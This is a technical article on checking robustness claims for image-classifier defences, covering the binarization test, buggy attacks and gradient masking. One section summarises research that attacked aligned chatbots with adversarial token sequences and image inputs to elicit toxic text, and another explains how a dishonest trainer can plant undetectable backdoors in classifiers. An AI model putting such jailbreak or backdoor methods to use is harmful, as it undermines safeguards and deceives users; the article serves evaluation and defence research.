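Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, set out to make a classifier robust without adversarial training. Their defence shrinks a 32 by 32 image to 16 by 16, 8 by 8 and 4 by 4, scales these copies back up, and stacks them with the original into one input with 12 colour channels instead of three. It also shifts each of the four images by up to three pixels, slightly changes its contrast and colour, and adds random noise. The paper gives the noise strength as 0.1 in one place and 0.2 in another, for pixel values from 0 to 1. Both are more than three times epsilon, which is about 0.03.

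The defence also uses predictions from inside the network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a linear readout on each layer and found that an attack on the last layer hardly affected the predictions from most of the earlier ones. When an image of a dog was altered so that the whole network classified it as a car, the readouts from the middle layers still classified it as a dog. They therefore combine the predictions of many layers into what they call a self-ensemble.

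Averaging these predictions would be risky, because one layer with an extreme score could outweigh all the others. Fort and Lakshminarayanan use a rule of their own, CrossMax. Let z with subscripts n and c be the score that layer n gives to class c. CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. For each class, it then subtracts the highest value that any layer gives it, and keeps the third-highest result. These steps amount to

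$$\hat z_{n,c} = z_{n,c} - \max_j z_{n,j}, \qquad Y_c = \hat z_{(3),c} - \hat z_{(1),c} ,$$

where (1) and (3) mark the highest and third-highest values for class c across the layers. The class with the highest Y wins.

Written this way, the rule gives an attacker no useful gradient for lowering the true class's score when at least three layers rank that class first. Those layers' adjusted values for the class are all 0, so its final score is 0 and stays exactly 0 when the image changes slightly. The attacker can still try to raise a wrong class's score by narrowing the gap between that class's highest and third-highest values. But one way to narrow the gap is to make the layer that most favours the wrong class favour it less, which works against the attacker's goal. The layers that set the score can also change from one step to the next. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this last effect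 and compare it to a game of cat and mouse.

### Why it looked convincing

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested their defence with the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised defences, with epsilon at 8/255. Without adversarial training, a combination of three self-ensembles kept 71.88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.16% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The best models on the RobustBench leaderboard at the time had 73.71% and 42.67%. Light adversarial training raised the new defence to 78.13% and 51.28%. They presented the work as a poster at a NeurIPS workshop on adversarial machine learning.

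There was already reason to treat these figures with some caution. The CIFAR-10 results come from 128 images, so the margin of error is 7 or 8 points, more than the claimed lead. The same table gives lower accuracies after AutoAttack's two attacks, 68.75% on CIFAR-10 and 37.32% on CIFAR-100. The headline figures apparently come from feeding the attacked images back through the model with fresh randomness, which removes attacks that succeeded only by chance. On CIFAR-100, the defence beats the leaderboard only if the higher figure is used.

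The pictures of adversarial examples were perhaps more persuasive than the numbers. Attacks on an ordinary network produce changes that look like meaningless noise to people, but attacks on this defence produced changes that resembled the target class. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a model whose adversarial examples usually look meaningful to people will also be robust. A reader might reasonably think that gradients this informative could not be masked.

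That inference is weaker than it looks, because a gradient can point roughly towards a cat and still be a poor guide to the nearest image that the model calls a cat. The paper also contains evidence against relying on appearances. Fort and Lakshminarayanan got recognisable pictures from ordinary pretrained classifiers, which are not robust, when they built a perturbation as a sum of changes at several resolutions.

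To check for gradient masking, Ensemble Everything Everywhere varies the two subtractions in CrossMax, and it concludes from the results on a full model that masking is very unlikely. In a related experiment on ten separate networks, with epsilon at 4/255, robust accuracy was 22% with both subtractions in the published order, 0% with the order reversed, and at most 4% with only one subtraction or neither. The paper takes this as support for its design. But if CrossMax worked mainly by obstructing the attack, small changes to it could affect robust accuracy just as much.

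### A pass rate of 60%

In November 2024, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues re-examined the defence in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, which was corrected and retitled *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* in February 2025. They ran the binarization test with the original evaluation code. The attack passed on 60% of the inputs, but on the other 40% it missed an adversarial example that was certain to exist.

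The result is far below the pass mark of 0.95 but far above the 0.04 that Zimmermann and colleagues measured for the evaluation with the unfrozen statistics. An attack with a partly useful gradient could produce such a score, and that explanation would be consistent with the recognisable pictures.

Zhang and colleagues do not report how many inputs they used or how often random guessing succeeded (the R-ASR). The number of inputs hardly matters to the verdict. Even with only 20, an attack with a true success rate of 95% would score 60% or less about three times in a million. The missing R-ASR matters more. Without it, a score of 60% could come from an attack barely better than guessing or from a test that was too hard, so the case against the original evaluation needed a better attack.

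### Repairing the attack

To see why the attack performed poorly, Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around the images, since a jagged loss makes gradients unreliable. From the plots, they identified the randomness and CrossMax as two sources of gradient masking.

For the randomness they used expectation over transformation (EoT), the standard name for averaging gradients over a defence's random choices. If r stands for one random draw of the noise, shifts and colour changes, the attack estimates

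$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f(x; r), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_x L(f(x; r_k), y) .$$

The attack then follows the average loss rather than the loss for one draw. The random error in the estimate shrinks with the square root of K. Suppose the error for one pixel value in a single draw follows a bell curve with a standard deviation five times the true gradient. PGD would then move that pixel in the right direction 58% of the time with one draw, 81% with 20 and 98% with 100. Each step requires K gradient computations.

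Averaging was probably not enough. The AutoAttack version in the original evaluation already averages over 20 draws, and averaging over more cannot restore a gradient that CrossMax makes zero in every draw.

Zhang and colleagues therefore also attacked a version of the model without CrossMax and transferred the resulting images to the full defence. Replacing CrossMax with a plain average of the layers' scores, for example, lets every layer contribute to the gradient. The white-box setting allows this, and the attack succeeds only if the full defence mislabels the final image.

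| Robust accuracy at epsilon = 8/255 | Original attack | Corrected new attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 61.8% | 10.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 47.9% | 13.6% |

Each figure comes from 100 inputs, so the new results have a margin of error of about 6 or 7 points. That is small compared with the drops of 51 and 34 points, but it leaves room for disagreement about how much robustness remains. The defence probably retains some robustness on both datasets.

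### The bug in the first version

The first version of the critique reported robust accuracy close to zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) explains why that was wrong. Fort tried to reproduce the attack with separate code that tracked the size of every perturbation, got inconsistent results, and traced them to an error in the critics' repository. Jie Zhang confirmed the error on 10 December 2024, and Florian Tramèr acknowledged it publicly two days later.

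The new attack ran PGD for up to 20 rounds, each starting from the result of the last. Within a round, the code correctly kept every pixel value within 8/255 of the image it had been given. But from the second round on, that image was the already altered one:

```
faulty:
    x = clean image
    repeat 20 times:
        x = PGD(start = x, centre of cube = x, limit = 8/255)

correct:
    x = clean image
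    repeat 20 times:
        x = PGD(start = x, centre of cube = clean image, limit = 8/255)
```

The cube moved with the image, so the total change could grow with each round. When Fort replicated the code, the largest change was 8/255 after one round, about 15.8/255 after two, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. Twenty rounds allow up to 160/255. No classifier could be robust under such a limit, because a change of 128/255 is enough to turn every picture into the same plain grey square.

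The binarization test would not have caught this bug if its success check used only the label. It would have given the faulty attack a higher score, because an attack that can leave the permitted cube can reach many more images, some of them much easier to find.

The pixel example shows how much easier. There the planted point scores 3,072 and the threshold is about 3,069. If an attack moves every value by m times epsilon and gets a share q of the directions right, it scores

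$$3072 \, m \, (2q - 1) .$$

With m = 1, the attack must get almost every direction right. With m = 2, it needs only 75% of them, and with m = 4, only 62.5%. If pixel values had no upper or lower limit, 20 rounds would lower the requirement to 52.5%, barely better than chance. A weak attack could then get a perfect score without coming near the planted point.

If the success check also measures the distance from the clean image, the same bug lowers the score, because images that exceed the distance limit count as failures. The check has to be independent of the attack. The faulty code enforced a limit of 8/255 but measured the distance from the wrong image, so a check that took its reference image from the same variable would have accepted every result.

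For this reason, it is safer to save the adversarial examples and check them with a separate program, as Zhang and colleagues do in the corrected version. The program should load the clean images from the original dataset, match each to its saved counterpart, and compute the largest change to any pixel value, allowing for tiny rounding errors. It should then confirm that all values are in the valid range and run the defence again on the saved files. If the evaluator saves 8-bit images, no value may differ by more than 8. Rounding to 8 bits can also make an attack that barely succeeded fail, so the program should check the predicted label after saving.

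The bug did not affect the 60%, which came from the original attack. Most of the fall in robust accuracy also survived the correction.

### The defence's side

Fort maintains that the defence keeps meaningful robustness. Using adaptive attacks limited to 8/255, Fort measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. That model used predictions from all 54 layers of a large network, whereas the critics had attacked a weaker demonstration version from a public notebook. This is a fair objection to treating 13.6% as the figure for every version of the defence. But Fort does not report the number of images or the attack settings, and a result a little over 20% would still be less than half of the 48% first reported.

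Fort also argues that some successful attacks should not count as errors. At a lecture in November 2024, Fort showed an audience two attacked images, a house that the model classified as a road and a sea that it classified as a mountain. When given a short list of classes, most people chose the same ones as the model. If a perturbation does change what people see, the usual threat model is wrong to count the model's new answer as an error. But two chosen images are weak evidence for this, and Fort reports no answers for the unaltered versions, which may also be hard to recognise at CIFAR's resolution. The leaderboard counts such images as errors for every model, so excluding them for one defence would make the comparison unfair.

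### Later uses of the idea

Published uses of the binarization test itself seem to be rare, but researchers have applied its principle to language models. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tried to make chatbots produce toxic text by adding up to 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) to a conversation. Two existing attacks, ARCA and GBDA, succeeded at most 8% of the time on Vicuna, a model trained to avoid such output, which meant either that Vicuna was robust or that the attacks were weak.

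Short pieces of text can be searched by brute force, so they did not need to replace a layer. Following a method by Lucas and colleagues, they took prompts from Wikipedia, tried up to a million token sequences in front of each, and recorded what GPT-2, a small older model, wrote next. For example, GPT-2 nearly always writes "Obama" after "Barack", but a few unusual sequences in front of the prompt lead to something else. In each test, the attack had to trigger a continuation that occurred about once in a million tries. The brute-force search had already found a sequence that triggered it, so a solution certainly existed.

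ARCA solved 11.1% of these tests and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they reached 30.6% and 9.5%. Carlini and colleagues concluded that the attacks' failures on Vicuna did not prove it was robust. They also found that attacks through images succeeded every time on models that accept both images and text, including some built on Vicuna.

This version avoids a weakness of binarization because it leaves the model under attack unmodified. Its own weakness is that brute force solves 100% of the tests by construction, so that figure can't be used to compare guessing with an attack given the same number of tries. If one random sequence in a million works, a new search of a million would succeed about 63% of the time. The tests also used GPT-2 rather than Vicuna, because brute force took too much computation on larger models. Carlini and colleagues argue that an attack that fails on the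 easier model is unlikely to do better on a harder one.

More recently, Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, also plant cases in advance, but to test the defence rather than the attack. They give a small share of the training images wrong labels, train the defence as usual, and keep the images whose wrong labels the model has learned. They then use 20 steps of PGD to look for a permitted change that restores the true label. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 1% of its training images relabelled, PGD restored the true label in 91.10% of the learned cases, while an ordinary attack succeeded on 36.82% of correctly classified images.

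Jung and Szyller can therefore show that a defence has weak spots that average accuracy hides. But their procedure does not guarantee that an image with the true label exists within the limit, so PGD's failure on the remaining 8.9% does not show that the attack is weak.

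## What a low or high score says about a robustness claim

A test score measures an attack, so using it to judge a claim about a defence's robustness requires an assumption about how similar the two-class models are to the original one.

### What follows from a low score

Suppose a defence keeps 60% accuracy under an attack that scores only 0.10 on the binarization test. The argument against the 60% figure has five steps:

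1. Every two-class model in the test has an adversarial example within the permitted limit.
2. The attack missed it in 90% of these models.
3. The two-class models use the defence's own feature extractor, so whatever hindered the attack there probably hinders it on the original model too.
4. On many images, the attack would therefore have failed whether or not an adversarial example existed.
5. Its failure on the original model is weak evidence that those images have none.

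Bayes' rule shows how weak. If an image has no adversarial example, the attack always fails. If it has one, and the attack finds existing adversarial examples with probability s, the attack fails with probability 1 − s. A failed attack therefore changes the odds that the image is robust to

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1}{1 - s} .$$

When s is 0.04, a failed attack multiplies the odds by 1.04, which is almost no evidence. The factor is 2.5 when s is 0.60, and 20 when s is 0.95.

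The test score is only a rough guide to s on the original model. The original attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere scored 0.60. The real CIFAR-10 model misclassified 38.2% of images under that attack and 89.1% under a better one, so the original attack found at most 43% of the errors now known to exist. The gap was much wider for the detector by Yang and colleagues, where the original attack scored 0.26 but fooled the real defence on only about 1% of inputs, compared with more than 88% for a better attack. The score can also be too low, as with the honeypot detector, where an attack that always beat the real defence still failed the test. An evaluator should therefore not use the score to calculate a corrected robust accuracy.

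A low score removes a reason to believe the reported accuracy, but it does not show that the defence is broken. If someone attacked the adversarially trained network by Mądry and colleagues with a single tiny gradient step, the attack would fail the test, but the network would be just as robust as before.

### What follows from a high score

A high score shows that the attack can find adversarial examples through this feature extractor. It proves nothing about the original readout, which the test does not include. It also does not show that the attack would find every adversarial example in the original model, since those may be harder to reach than the planted ones.

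In their paper, Zimmermann and colleagues call passing the test a "necessary condition" and write that an attack that passes "might be powerful enough". But on the project's website, they write that passing produces "compelling evidence" of sufficient power. The paper's wording fits the results better, because two flawed evaluations passed.

Calling a pass "necessary" for an attack to be adequate is slightly too strong, because the attack on the honeypot detector failed the test but was plainly good enough to refute that defence's claim. Passing or failing is evidence about whether an attack is adequate, but doesn't settle it.

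### Reading the score together with the R-ASR

The same score can mean different things depending on how often random guessing succeeds.

| Test score | R-ASR | What it suggests | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The attack finds examples that guessing misses, which supports the evaluation | Check whatever the test replaced or left out |
| High | High | Very little, because a poor attack could score as well | Make the test harder and repeat it |
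| Low | Low | The attack is weak or the test is too hard | Run a different attack at the same settings |
| Low | High | The attack misses examples that guessing finds, so it probably has a serious fault | Look for a bug or a vanishing gradient |

A score of at least 0.95 counts as high, but there is no agreed threshold for a high R-ASR. With an R-ASR of 0.30, there are many images on which the attack can do better than random sampling, but only a few remain at 0.90.

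When both figures are low, a second attack can often show whether the first attack was too weak or the test was too hard. The original attack on the defence by Sarkar and colleagues scored 0.04, which on its own might have meant that the test was too hard. The corrected attack scored 1.0, so the test was passable. If every attack fails, the evaluator still doesn't know which explanation is right.

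A gradient attack should do at least as well as guessing, so a low score with a high R-ASR can mean that the attack's gradient is zero. An attack with zero gradient never leaves its starting point. If it starts from the clean image, it tests that same image at every step, while the random attack tries hundreds of different ones. Before drawing this conclusion, the evaluator should compare the two attacks' budgets, because an R-ASR based on 400 draws can exceed the score of a 20-step attack that would easily beat 20 random draws.

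### An illustration with the 2022 counts

The results for the thirteen published defences allow a rough calculation of how much a pass or fail should change someone's mind. Of the thirteen original attacks, all of them inadequate, eleven failed. Of the thirteen stronger attacks, four failed. If we treat the stronger attacks as adequate, a fail is 2.75 times as likely from a weak attack as from an adequate one:

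$$\frac{P(\text{fail} \mid \text{weak})}{P(\text{fail} \mid \text{adequate})} = \frac{11/13}{4/13} = 2.75 .$$

Suppose a reader is 80% sure that a new paper's evaluation is weak, which is odds of 4 to 1. A fail is 2.75 times as likely from a weak attack as from an adequate one, so it raises the odds to 4 × 2.75 = 11 to 1, or about 92%. A pass is 2/9 times as likely from a weak attack as from an adequate one, so it lowers the odds to 4 × 2/9, or about 0.89 to 1, which is about 47%.

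On these counts, a pass is stronger evidence than a fail, because it divides the odds by 4.5 while a fail multiplies them by only 2.75. This is surprising for a test meant to expose weak attacks, and it is due entirely to the four stronger attacks that failed. If those four were actually weak, they should not be counted as adequate, which leaves nine adequate attacks, none of which failed. A fail would then multiply the odds by infinity, but nine cases are too few to establish a failure rate of zero. They are compatible with a true rate as high as 28%, which would reduce the multiplier to about 3.

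These percentages are too uncertain to use for a real decision. Even if the 26 results were independent, the 95% range for the ratio of 2.75 would run from about 1.2 to 6.4. The reader's 92% could then be anywhere from 82% to 96%, and the 47% after a pass anywhere from 19% to 77%.

The results are not independent either, since each defence contributed two of them. Comparing the two attacks on each defence gives firmer evidence. In Zimmermann and colleagues' pass and fail list, seven defences failed the test with the original attack and passed with the stronger one, and none did the reverse. If the strength of the attack made no difference, all seven changes would go in that direction less than 1% of the time. The test can therefore rank two attacks on the same defence fairly well, but a reader of a new paper usually has a score for only one attack.

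The study's choice of cases is a bigger problem than their number. It included only large errors and no defence known to be robust, so the counts provide little evidence about slightly wrong evaluations or adequate attacks on good defences.

The starting figure of 80% is also an assumption, and it depends on what "weak" means. Croce and Hein lowered the reported accuracy by more than 10 points for only about a quarter of the models they re-evaluated. If "weak" means an error of that size, a starting figure based on those models would be about 25%. With the same two ratios, that becomes 48% after a fail and 7% after a pass. Two readers who start at 25% and 80% could therefore reasonably disagree about a paper after the same failed test.

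### Must any correct attack succeed?

Zimmermann and colleagues write in their abstract that "any correct attack must succeed" against the modified network, because an adversarial example certainly exists. This is true by definition if a correct attack is one that finds an adversarial example whenever there is one. No practical attack does this on every network, because an adversarial example can exist where no computationally feasible search would find it.

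Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that this can happen under standard cryptographic assumptions. In their setup, a dishonest company trains a classifier for a client and keeps a secret key, which lets it alter any input slightly so that the classifier gives whatever answer the company wants. No efficient algorithm can detect the backdoor without the key, where "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

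One of their constructions works with any classifier and uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can feasibly sign messages, but anyone can check a signature with the matching public key. The company treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a signature, and adds the check to the classifier. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the classifier's answer. Otherwise, the answer is unchanged.

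A 512-bit signature would fit into the lowest bits of 512 of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, so no value would need to change by more than 1/255. If the original classifier was robust, the altered one has an adversarial example close to every input, but finding one without the key means forging a signature, even for someone who can see the signature check in the classifier's code.

The proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, exist. Most cryptographers believe they do, but nobody has proved it, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP.

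The other main construction hides the backdoor itself, even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network with one layer of cosines:

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi (g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big) .$$

An honest trainer draws the vectors g_i at random and then trains the weights w_i. A dishonest trainer draws vectors that look random but are chosen so that, for a secret vector k, every product g_i · k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to any input therefore shifts each cosine by about half a period. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the answer.

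This proof needs a more specific assumption, about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that even a quantum computer cannot efficiently solve at least one of two problems about finding or measuring short vectors in an arbitrary lattice. They also give a version for networks with one layer of ReLUs, a more common building block. That version assumes that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard.

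If the honest network had no adversarial examples, an efficient attack that found some in the dishonest one would tell the two networks apart, and the proof rules this out. However, anyone who sees both an altered input and its original can subtract the two and recover the secret k. The signature construction does not have this weakness, but its check is visible in the code.

A backdoored classifier could get an excellent test score. If the backdoor's signature check acts on the final answer, the evaluator removes it along with the original readout. PGD might then find every planted point in the two-class models, even though it will never find the adversarial example that the original model has next to each image.

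An attack can also score low even though it works perfectly on the original model. Suppose a network's features include a 2,000-bit cryptographic hash of the image, which changes unpredictably when any pixel value changes, and the original readout gives these bits zero weight. The new readout may use them, because 2,000 effectively random bits are enough to separate one planted point from 1,000 other images. An attack would then have to find an image whose hash nearly matches that of the planted point, and no known method does this much faster than guessing. Every practical attack would therefore fail the test.

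These examples prove that such failures are possible, but they don't show how often they happen. The backdoors require a dishonest trainer, and an honest researcher has no reason to put a hash among a classifier's features. In published work, most failed attacks failed for reasons that a better attack overcame. Based on this experience, it is reasonable to expect a good attack to pass a moderately difficult test, but the guarantee that an adversarial example exists does not imply that the attack will pass.

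Hard-to-find adversarial examples also raise the question of what "robust" should mean. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss earlier work by Garg, Jha, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, who built classifiers for certain tasks. Adversarial examples for these classifiers may exist, but no efficient attacker can find them. A classifier with such examples is not robust under the usual threat model, because the epsilon-ball contains an error. It may still be safe enough for a user who worries only about attackers with realistic computing power. A backdoored classifier looks the same to anyone without the key, but the key holder can fool it at will.

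### What the new readout hides

The argument from a low score depends on the two-class model being a close relative of the original. The two models share a feature extractor, but they may use its features very differently. If f_k is the k-th feature, the gradient that the attack follows in the test is

$$\nabla_x m(x) = \sum_k w_k \, \nabla_x f_k(x) .$$

In the original model, the gradient of the difference between two class scores is a sum of the same terms with different weights. An obstacle that affects every feature, such as a rounding step at the start of the network, will appear in both sums, but one that affects only some features may appear in only one.

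The new readout's weights can be almost unrelated to the original classifier's. A ten-class classifier's decisions depend on the differences between its ten weight vectors, which span at most nine dimensions. If the network has 640 features and the new weight vector w points in a random direction, only about 1.4% (9/640) of its squared length lies in those nine dimensions. The new readout would then mostly use combinations of features that the original classifier ignores.

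The new readout could let a weak attack pass the test. Suppose a defence copies the pixel values unchanged to the last layer, where the original readout gives them zero weight and relies on features with useless gradients. The new readout can separate the planted point using the copied pixels alone, as in the worked example with pixels as features. PGD would then pass the test easily but still fail against the original model because of gradient masking.

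A partial remedy is to keep the original readout and train the new two-class layer on its ten class scores, so that every gradient has to pass through the original last layer. This is not part of the published procedure, and it makes the test easier to pass by random guessing, because a random image has to resemble the planted point in only ten numbers instead of hundreds. The evaluator would need to check that the R-ASR stays low and that the new layer can still separate the points. If both hold, the result is better evidence about the model in the robustness claim.

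Zimmermann and colleagues match the range of the original class scores, so the test should reproduce a gradient that vanishes because the scores are too large. It will miss other faults in the part of the model that the evaluator removes. For example, if a defence rounds its class scores to whole numbers, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, but an evaluator who replaces both the linear layer and the rounding step gets a two-class model with a usable gradient.

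**Losses for more than two classes.** Most of the differences between losses disappear in a two-class model, so a pass does not show that the evaluator chose a good loss. The choice can matter a lot on the original models. In Croce and Hein's model-by-model comparison, the difference-of-logits loss was up to 21% worse than their DLR loss and never more than 5% better.

**How the evaluation calls the attack.** A working attack can receive the wrong labels, as happened with the defence by Sen and colleagues. The evaluation script might also load the wrong version of the model or pass the attack a smaller epsilon than the paper reports. A new script written for the test won't contain these errors, so the test can't reveal them. It is better to run the whole original script and swap in the two-class model where the script loads the defence. Even then, the test will miss an error that affects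 only misclassified images.

### Tuning an attack to the test

Researchers who want their defence to look robust could make the test too easy, which a low R-ASR guards against. They could also adjust the attack until it passes the test.

Much of this adjustment is legitimate. Zimmermann and colleagues themselves used the test this way when they corrected the attack on the defence by Sarkar and colleagues. When researchers use the same attack on the original model, any real improvement to the attack also lowers the accuracy they can report.

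A change to an attack is a problem if it helps only on the test. Planted points usually lie at corners of the cube, so an attack could reach them more often by finally moving every pixel value to the nearest end of its range, but this might not help against the original model. An attack could also check whether the model has two classes and, if so, switch to a stronger method. That would be fraud, but something similar can happen by accident if the test and the attack use the same random seed, because the attack's random starting point might then be the planted point itself.

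In their paper, Zimmermann and colleagues do not discuss researchers who deliberately tune an attack to the test. The closest they come is the inverted test for detectors, which catches attacks that ignore the detector. They also encourage people who propose defences to write their own tests. This makes sense technically because designers know their defence best, but it gives the people who gain most from a pass even more control over the test.

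A few rules would prevent most of the abuse. Researchers should publish the attack code and use the same version and settings on both the original and the two-class models. The test should use its own random seed. If the researchers tried several attacks on the test, they should run all of them on the original model and count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. An outside evaluator can also draw new planted points and repeat the test, which takes far less work than designing a new attack.

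### What to do after a fail

After a failing score, the evaluator should first check the test itself by confirming that the code counts the planted point as a success and that some other attack can pass at the same settings. If the test is sound, the evaluator should check the attack code, including whether the gradient is zero and whether the model changes while the attack runs. The evaluator then has to run the corrected attack on the original model and should report the new accuracy along with the failing score. If no attack passes, the evaluator should say so and present the robust accuracy as an upper bound that may be far too high.

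If the author changes the defence in response, the old results no longer apply. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes a first attack on *Sabre*, a defence accepted at a leading conference in 2024, that removed an unnecessary piece of code replacing the true gradient of one step with an approximation. A later version of the defence needed such an approximation but lacked it. Adding it, again by changing one line, raised the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 100%. On handwritten digits, where this version turned every pixel black or white, the attack succeeded 21% of the time, compared with a published rate of 13% against that rounding step alone. The designers then supplied another fix, and Carlini (2024) reports in *yet another broken defense* that changing a single line broke the fixed version too.

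A reviewer can object to the evaluation without breaking the defence, by pointing to the failed test and asking for either an attack that passes or evidence that the test was too hard. If the authors cannot produce either, the paper may still contain an interesting idea, but its robust accuracy should not be a reason to accept it. The reviewer should not write that the defence is broken, because the test does not show this. Carlini wrote his account of Sabre partly to teach readers to catch the kind of mistake that Sabre's reviewers missed.

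A reader who finds a failed test in a published paper should leave the paper's accuracy figure out of any ranking of defences and should not rely on the defence to protect a real system. They should then look for a later attack by someone else. If there is none, they know about as much as they would have without the original evaluation, and should fall back on what they know about similar defences. They might expect some real robustness from a new variant of adversarial training, though less than the paper reports. Past results give little reason to expect any from a defence that works by making gradients hard to compute.

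## Other ways to check a robustness evaluation

The binarization test runs an attack on a modified model, so it can miss faults in the original readout or in the script that calls the attack. Other checks work on the unmodified defence. The ones that take the least work look for results that should not occur if the attack works.

### Warning signs in the original run

An evaluator can rerun the attack with no limit on how much it changes each image, as long as all pixel values stay valid. The attack can then replace a picture of a cat with one of a truck, so every image has an adversarial example and robust accuracy should fall to zero. If it does not, either the attack's search or the evaluation script is faulty. As in the binarization test, the correct result is known in advance, but this check doesn't require planting an adversarial example or modifying the model.

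An attack with a larger perturbation limit needs enough steps to reach that limit. Twenty steps of 2/255 can change a pixel value by at most 40/255, however large the limit is, and crossing the full range from 0 to 1 takes 128 such steps.

An unbounded attack can also expose a bug that the binarization test cannot detect. In the evaluation of Sen and colleagues' defence, the script gave the attack the predicted label instead of the true one. An unbounded attack with this bug would push some misclassified images onto their correct label, so accuracy would stay above zero. But the check is easy to pass, because adversarial examples are abundant without a perturbation limit. An attack that passes may still miss the few that lie within 8/255.

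Plotting robust accuracy against epsilon gives more detail but takes a few more attack runs. Accuracy should never rise as epsilon grows, because the larger cube of allowed changes contains the smaller one. On CIFAR-10, accuracy should be at most 10% by an epsilon of 128/255, because every picture can then be changed into the same grey square, and the model gives that square only one of the ten labels.

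It is also a warning sign when a black-box attack, which uses only the model's outputs, beats a gradient attack, which can also use the weights. This usually means that the gradients are masked. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes the RobustBench leaderboard's flag for this problem, which appears when Square Attack, the black-box part of AutoAttack, lowers accuracy more than the gradient-based parts do.

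Black-box attacks need many queries, and they can fail on the same images as a weak gradient attack. Square Attack did slightly worse than PGD on the defence by Mustafa and colleagues, so comparing the two would not have shown that PGD was too weak, but FAB broke the defence almost completely.

Evaluators can also plot the loss at each step of the attack to see whether the attack was still improving when it stopped. Plotting the loss on a two-dimensional slice through the space of images shows whether the loss surface is smooth, jagged or flat. One axis usually follows the direction in which the attack moved. A 50 by 50 grid takes 2,500 runs of the network per image. Such plots helped explain why the first attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere was weak, but they show only two of 3,072 dimensions, and someone has to judge them by eye.

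In 2019, Carlini and other researchers published a guide to good evaluation, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. According to Pintor and colleagues, most researchers neglected such advice because it is hard to apply. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences, all published after the guide.

### Six automatic indicators

Pintor and colleagues turned this kind of advice into six numerical checks, each tied to a particular way for a gradient attack to fail.

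| Indicator | When it fires | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| I1: unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Use a differentiable approximation of the faulty component |
| I2: unstable predictions | The loss varies sharply very close to the image | Average over random copies of the image |
| I3: silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a different image | Return the best image found |
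| I4: incomplete optimisation | The loss was still improving at the end | Use more steps or larger ones |
| I5: transfer failure | The result fools a substitute model but not the defence | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
| I6: unbounded attack fails | The attack finds nothing even without a limit | Change the loss |

I2 compares the loss L₀ at the image with the losses L₁ to L₁₀₀ at 100 random points nearby:

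$$V(x) = \min\left(\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\left|\frac{L_0 - L_i}{L_0}\right|,\; 1\right).$$

The check flags a problem if V is at least 10%. The points lie within a straight-line distance of 0.001, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. On a CIFAR-10 image, a distance of 0.001 changes a typical pixel value by about 1/200 of one colour level. If the loss changes by 10% over such a small distance, the attack can get almost no usable direction from it.

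I4 automates the plot of the loss over time. If L̂ is the best loss that the attack has reached so far and n is the number of steps, the indicator computes

$$D(x) = \frac{|\hat L^{(n)} - \hat L^{(n-10)}|}{\max_i \hat L^{(i)} - \min_i \hat L^{(i)}}$$

and fires if the last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement. For a ten-step attack, the last ten steps are the whole run, so the indicator fires whenever the attack makes any progress.

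I3 detects a fault that Pintor and colleagues were the first to describe. Many attack implementations return the last image they reach, even when it is not adversarial and an earlier one was. They found this fault in the PGD code of the four most-used Python attack libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. When they repeated the original attack on k-winners-take-all, the model kept 67% accuracy, but the attack had found and discarded an adversarial example for 23% of the images.

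To test the indicators, Pintor and colleagues re-evaluated seven defences on 100 images each and applied the suggested repairs.

| Defence | Indicators that fired | Accuracy, original attack | Accuracy, repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | I1, I6 | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | I2, I3, I4, I6 | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | I2, I3, I4 | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble of networks trained to disagree | I4, I6 | 48% | 0% |
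| JPEG compression | I5 | 74% | 1% |
| Detector by Yu and colleagues | I4, I6 | 77% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection (detector) | I4, I6 | 75% | 3% |

No indicator flagged either of the two evaluations considered sound, one of an undefended network and one of an adversarially trained network with 48% accuracy. The binarization study did not include a robust defence like the second network, but two sound evaluations are too few to estimate the indicators' false alarm rate. Most of the flawed evaluations were already known to be flawed, as in the binarization study.

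The indicators remain useful after an attack has been repaired. I4 and I6 still fired on k-winners-take-all after the repaired attack had cut the defense's accuracy to 9%, probably correctly. That attack averaged across 2,000 random copies of each image, a tenth of the number Tramèr and colleagues used to break the adversarially trained version almost completely.

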